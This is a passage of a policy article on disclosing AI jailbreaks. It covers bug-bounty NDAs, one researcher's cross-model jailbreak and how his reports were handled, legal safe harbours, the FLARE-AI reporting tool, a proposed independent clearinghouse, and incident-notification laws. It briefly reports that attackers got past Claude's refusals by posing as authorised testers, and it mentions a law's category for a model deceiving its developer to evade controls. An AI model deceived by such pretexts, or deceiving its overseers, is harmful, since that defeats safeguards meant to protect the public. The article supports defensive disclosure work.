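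Anthropic's policies seem to conflict. In its ordinary bug bounty rules, Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations, but the NDA covers "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities". Anthropic could reasonably argue that a similar weakness in another company's model is a separate finding, but a participant would be taking a risk by assuming so. Someone who already has a technique that works on several models would do better to tell the other developers before signing, or to get written permission.

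Anthropic's policy for flaws it finds in other organisations' software has included a 90-day disclosure timeline, and the company will apply new timelines to reports it makes from January 2027. Its closed jailbreak programme, however, gives participants no date after which they may publish.

Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially with no guarantee of payment. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, users on the technology forum Hacker News objected that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected their submissions. One wrote that the work suited them but an NDA was a lot to ask. We can't tell from a few forum posts how many skilled testers stay away. Testers who stay away may publish their jailbreaks on social media instead, and Anthropic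 has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, some people may sell them on a black market.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper would keep NDAs but limit them to full prompts and harmful answers, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. They also want researchers to be able to appeal a severity grade to an independent expert. A developer could still overrule the expert, but it would need approval from its leadership and would have to count the case in published statistics. A company that often graded findings too low would damage its reputation. This would be a clear improvement, though readers would learn little from the statistics if a company received only a few reports a year.

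### Rich Barton-Cooper's reports

In September 2025, Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, found a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models. By his account, he needed two to three hours to get it working reliably on one model. After about three days, he had confirmed that it worked unchanged on three of the four leading models he tried.

He began reporting it that month wherever he could. Some developers had no obvious way to report it, and SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply to his October email. Gleave and Barton-Cooper write that they had to approach people they knew inside the companies to get attention for a finding. Most researchers don't have such contacts, so a serious report from a stranger could easily go unread.

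Barton-Cooper later published test results for 23 models but withheld the prompt, and offered a fuller private report to developers and government institutes. By then, newer Grok models resisted the technique much better. SpaceXAI may have acted on his email or improved its safeguards for other reasons, but he has had no confirmation either way. Such confirmation would help a finder decide whether it is safe to publish.

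This is one researcher's account, and he is campaigning for a different system. An automated reply doesn't prove that nobody read the report, but SpaceXAI could have prevented much of the uncertainty with a short message confirming that it had received the evidence and saying whether it had reproduced the result. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of software flaws within three business days.

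### Legal risk and safe harbour

To test a model's safeguards, a researcher usually has to ask for things that the developer's usage policy forbids. The developer could close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue. Researchers in the United States may also worry about two federal laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical protections. It is unclear how far either law applies to someone who only types prompts into a chatbot, and that uncertainty can deter a researcher who can't afford a lawyer.

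A safe harbour reduces this risk. Meta's bug bounty terms say that if researchers follow the rules, Meta will not sue them or complain about them to the police, and the terms specifically mention claims under both laws. However, the promise applies to people reporting a security issue, and Meta alone decides whether they have complied. Someone who reports a jailbreak through the Llama feedback form may not qualify.

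Anthropic's safe harbour has a similar gap. The company promises not to take legal action over research that follows its disclosure policy, and again it alone decides whether the research does. The policy excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models, but a few lines later the company invites people to email their jailbreaks. A researcher who does so can't be certain that the safe harbour covers the testing behind the report. Gleave and Barton-Cooper describe this as a general problem, since developers often leave jailbreaks out of the programmes their legal promises cover.

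A promise not to sue wouldn't necessarily stop a developer from suspending the researcher's account either. In 2024, Longpre and other researchers proposed a legal safe harbour for good-faith research and a separate technical safe harbour, which would keep developers from suspending researchers' accounts for such work. For example, independent institutions could vet researchers in advance, or developers could provide a fair way to appeal. In 2025, Longpre and a larger group called for standard reports of AI flaws, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and shared systems to pass each report to everyone affected.

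Developers have good reason to be cautious about exempting researchers' accounts from bans. Attackers in several recorded intrusions got past Claude's refusals by claiming to be authorised testers, and they could make the same claim to avoid a ban. Vetting researchers before they start testing is a reasonable safeguard. The closed bounties already do this, but participants must accept an NDA to get the protection. A developer could instead register researchers without restricting what they later publish.

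There is little sign that developers have adopted a full safe harbour for jailbreak research since 2024. HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounties, has a field in its programme records for an AI-specific safe harbour, but that field is empty in the May 2026 record of Anthropic's bug bounty. This alone is weak evidence because several other fields are empty too, but it fits the published terms, which put jailbreaks out of scope. The cyber programme may be the best example of progress, since Anthropic explicitly invites anyone to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 and lets them publish.

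### FLARE-AI

A researcher whose jailbreak works on four companies' models may have to fill in four different forms. The 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three let people report anonymously. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about existing channels, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC.

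FLARE-AI, the tool they built in response, lets someone write one report and send it to several developers, coordinators and public databases. It has six required fields and asks further questions depending on the answers. It accepts reports of any kind of AI flaw, whether or not the flaw has harmed anyone, and reports can be anonymous. A person who wants to keep control of a report can download it and send it privately, and FLARE-AI then doesn't store it. The researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations on the design, including staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

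CERT/CC's involvement may make a report harder for a developer to ignore, because it comes from an established coordinator rather than a stranger. But FLARE-AI can't change what a developer accepts, and Google could still consider a jailbreak out of scope even if the report were perfectly completed. The tool also doesn't release anyone from an NDA, so a participant in a closed bounty may be unable to use it to report the same finding. Gleave and Barton-Cooper support FLARE-AI but point out that it is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to engage.

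### Sharing between developers

The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement under which its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can share jailbreak data and defenses. If the agreement works well, a researcher who reports a jailbreak to OpenAI could indirectly warn Google, which has no suitable reporting channel of its own.

However, the agreement is between companies, so other members will hear of a jailbreak only if the company that received the report passes it on. A company might hesitate to tell competitors about an embarrassing failure, and developers outside the Forum wouldn't hear about it. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want the members to publish how much they use the agreement. Without those figures, a finder can't safely assume that telling one developer is enough.

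### An independent clearinghouse

For the longer term, Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would take in jailbreak reports all year, grade them and alert every affected developer. It would verify the identity of each person who submits a report and ask outside specialists to check the most dangerous answers. Developers could use it to share data for training their classifiers. After the embargo, the clearinghouse would help finders publish and pay them from a fund that developers pay into. It would also publish statistics on how often people found jailbreaks of each model, how severe they were, and how long they took to fix.

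With the clearinghouse, a finder would need to report a jailbreak only once, a developer would no longer be the only judge of its own failures, and buyers could compare how long developers take to fix jailbreaks. CNAS, the Frontier Model Forum and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio have made proposals that overlap with it.

The clearinghouse would be hard to set up, though. Developers would be paying it to publish unflattering figures about them, and it might soften its grades to keep their support. Fees set in advance, or public money, would make it more independent. Identity checks would keep out some criminals, but also finders like Pliny who prefer to stay anonymous. The clearinghouse would have to store prompts that still work and answers that could help someone build a weapon. It would also need an agreed severity scale for biology and chemistry.

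Gleave and Barton-Cooper suspect that fear of liability also makes developers reluctant to acknowledge reports. Unlike a voluntary clearinghouse, legislators could reduce this fear by protecting companies that promptly fix a reported flaw, or they could make ignoring a report riskier than answering it.

### Legal duties to notify authorities

Laws and codes in California, New York and the EU require developers to tell authorities about serious AI incidents. They don't require people who find jailbreaks to report them. The requirements apply mainly once harm has occurred, so developers generally don't have to report a jailbreak that has hurt nobody.

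| Measure | Whom the developer tells | Deadline | Does a jailbreak without harm count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state | 72 hours | Probably not, after amendment |
| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Not as a serious incident, but it may require an updated risk report |
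| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | A federal clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities | None known | No clear duty |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: deaths or injuries after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth kind, which doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls. It doesn't cover a user deceiving the model.

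Even a jailbreak that leads to harm may fall below California's threshold. The theft of 150 gigabytes of Mexican government data was serious, but it caused no known deaths, and nobody has shown that it cost $1 billion. The law also requires the state to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. Someone who finds a jailbreak could use this channel, but a jailbreak that caused no harm wouldn't meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

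The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, was broader. It counted a critical failure of a model's technical controls, or unauthorised use of the model, as an incident if it clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could have qualified before anyone used it. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. If it applies California's definition of an incident, a jailbreak that has caused no harm won't count.

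The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a jailbreak that causes no harm doesn't count as one.

The Code also requires developers who sign it to give the AI Office a report explaining why they consider a model's most serious risks acceptable, and to update that report if they have reason to think the explanation no longer holds. Suppose a developer justified a release by arguing that its safeguards would stop nearly everyone from getting help with a biological weapon. A reliable universal jailbreak could undermine that argument even if only a friendly researcher had used it. The developer would then have to revise its report and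 share the new version with the AI Office. A minor jailbreak wouldn't require an update, and the developer makes the first judgement about whether a jailbreak is serious enough to require one.

The US executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a clearinghouse in which several federal agencies handle cybersecurity vulnerabilities. This is separate from the independent clearinghouse that Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose. The federal clearinghouse's name suggests that it deals with software flaws, so it might well accept reports of flaws that a jailbroken model discovers but not reports of the jailbreak itself. In its June account of the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic listed joining the federal clearinghouse among its commitments, which suggests that it regarded participation as voluntary.

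In the same account, Anthropic promised to notify the relevant parts of the US government when it identifies significant jailbreaks, and to share the new safeguards so that officials can test them. The promise covers jailbreaks that have harmed nobody, so it goes further than the state laws. But Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, and other developers are not obliged to do the same.

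A legal duty could instead depend on what a jailbreak makes possible. For example, a law could require a developer to tell a government testing body within a few days of confirming a universal jailbreak for biological, chemical or advanced cyber misuse, and exempt minor jailbreaks so that officials don't receive thousands of trivial reports. Such a law would need a clear definition of "universal", an agreed severity scale and a way to protect the reports from leaks. Officials would then learn of a serious jailbreak from the model's developer rather than from another company, as happened in June 2026.
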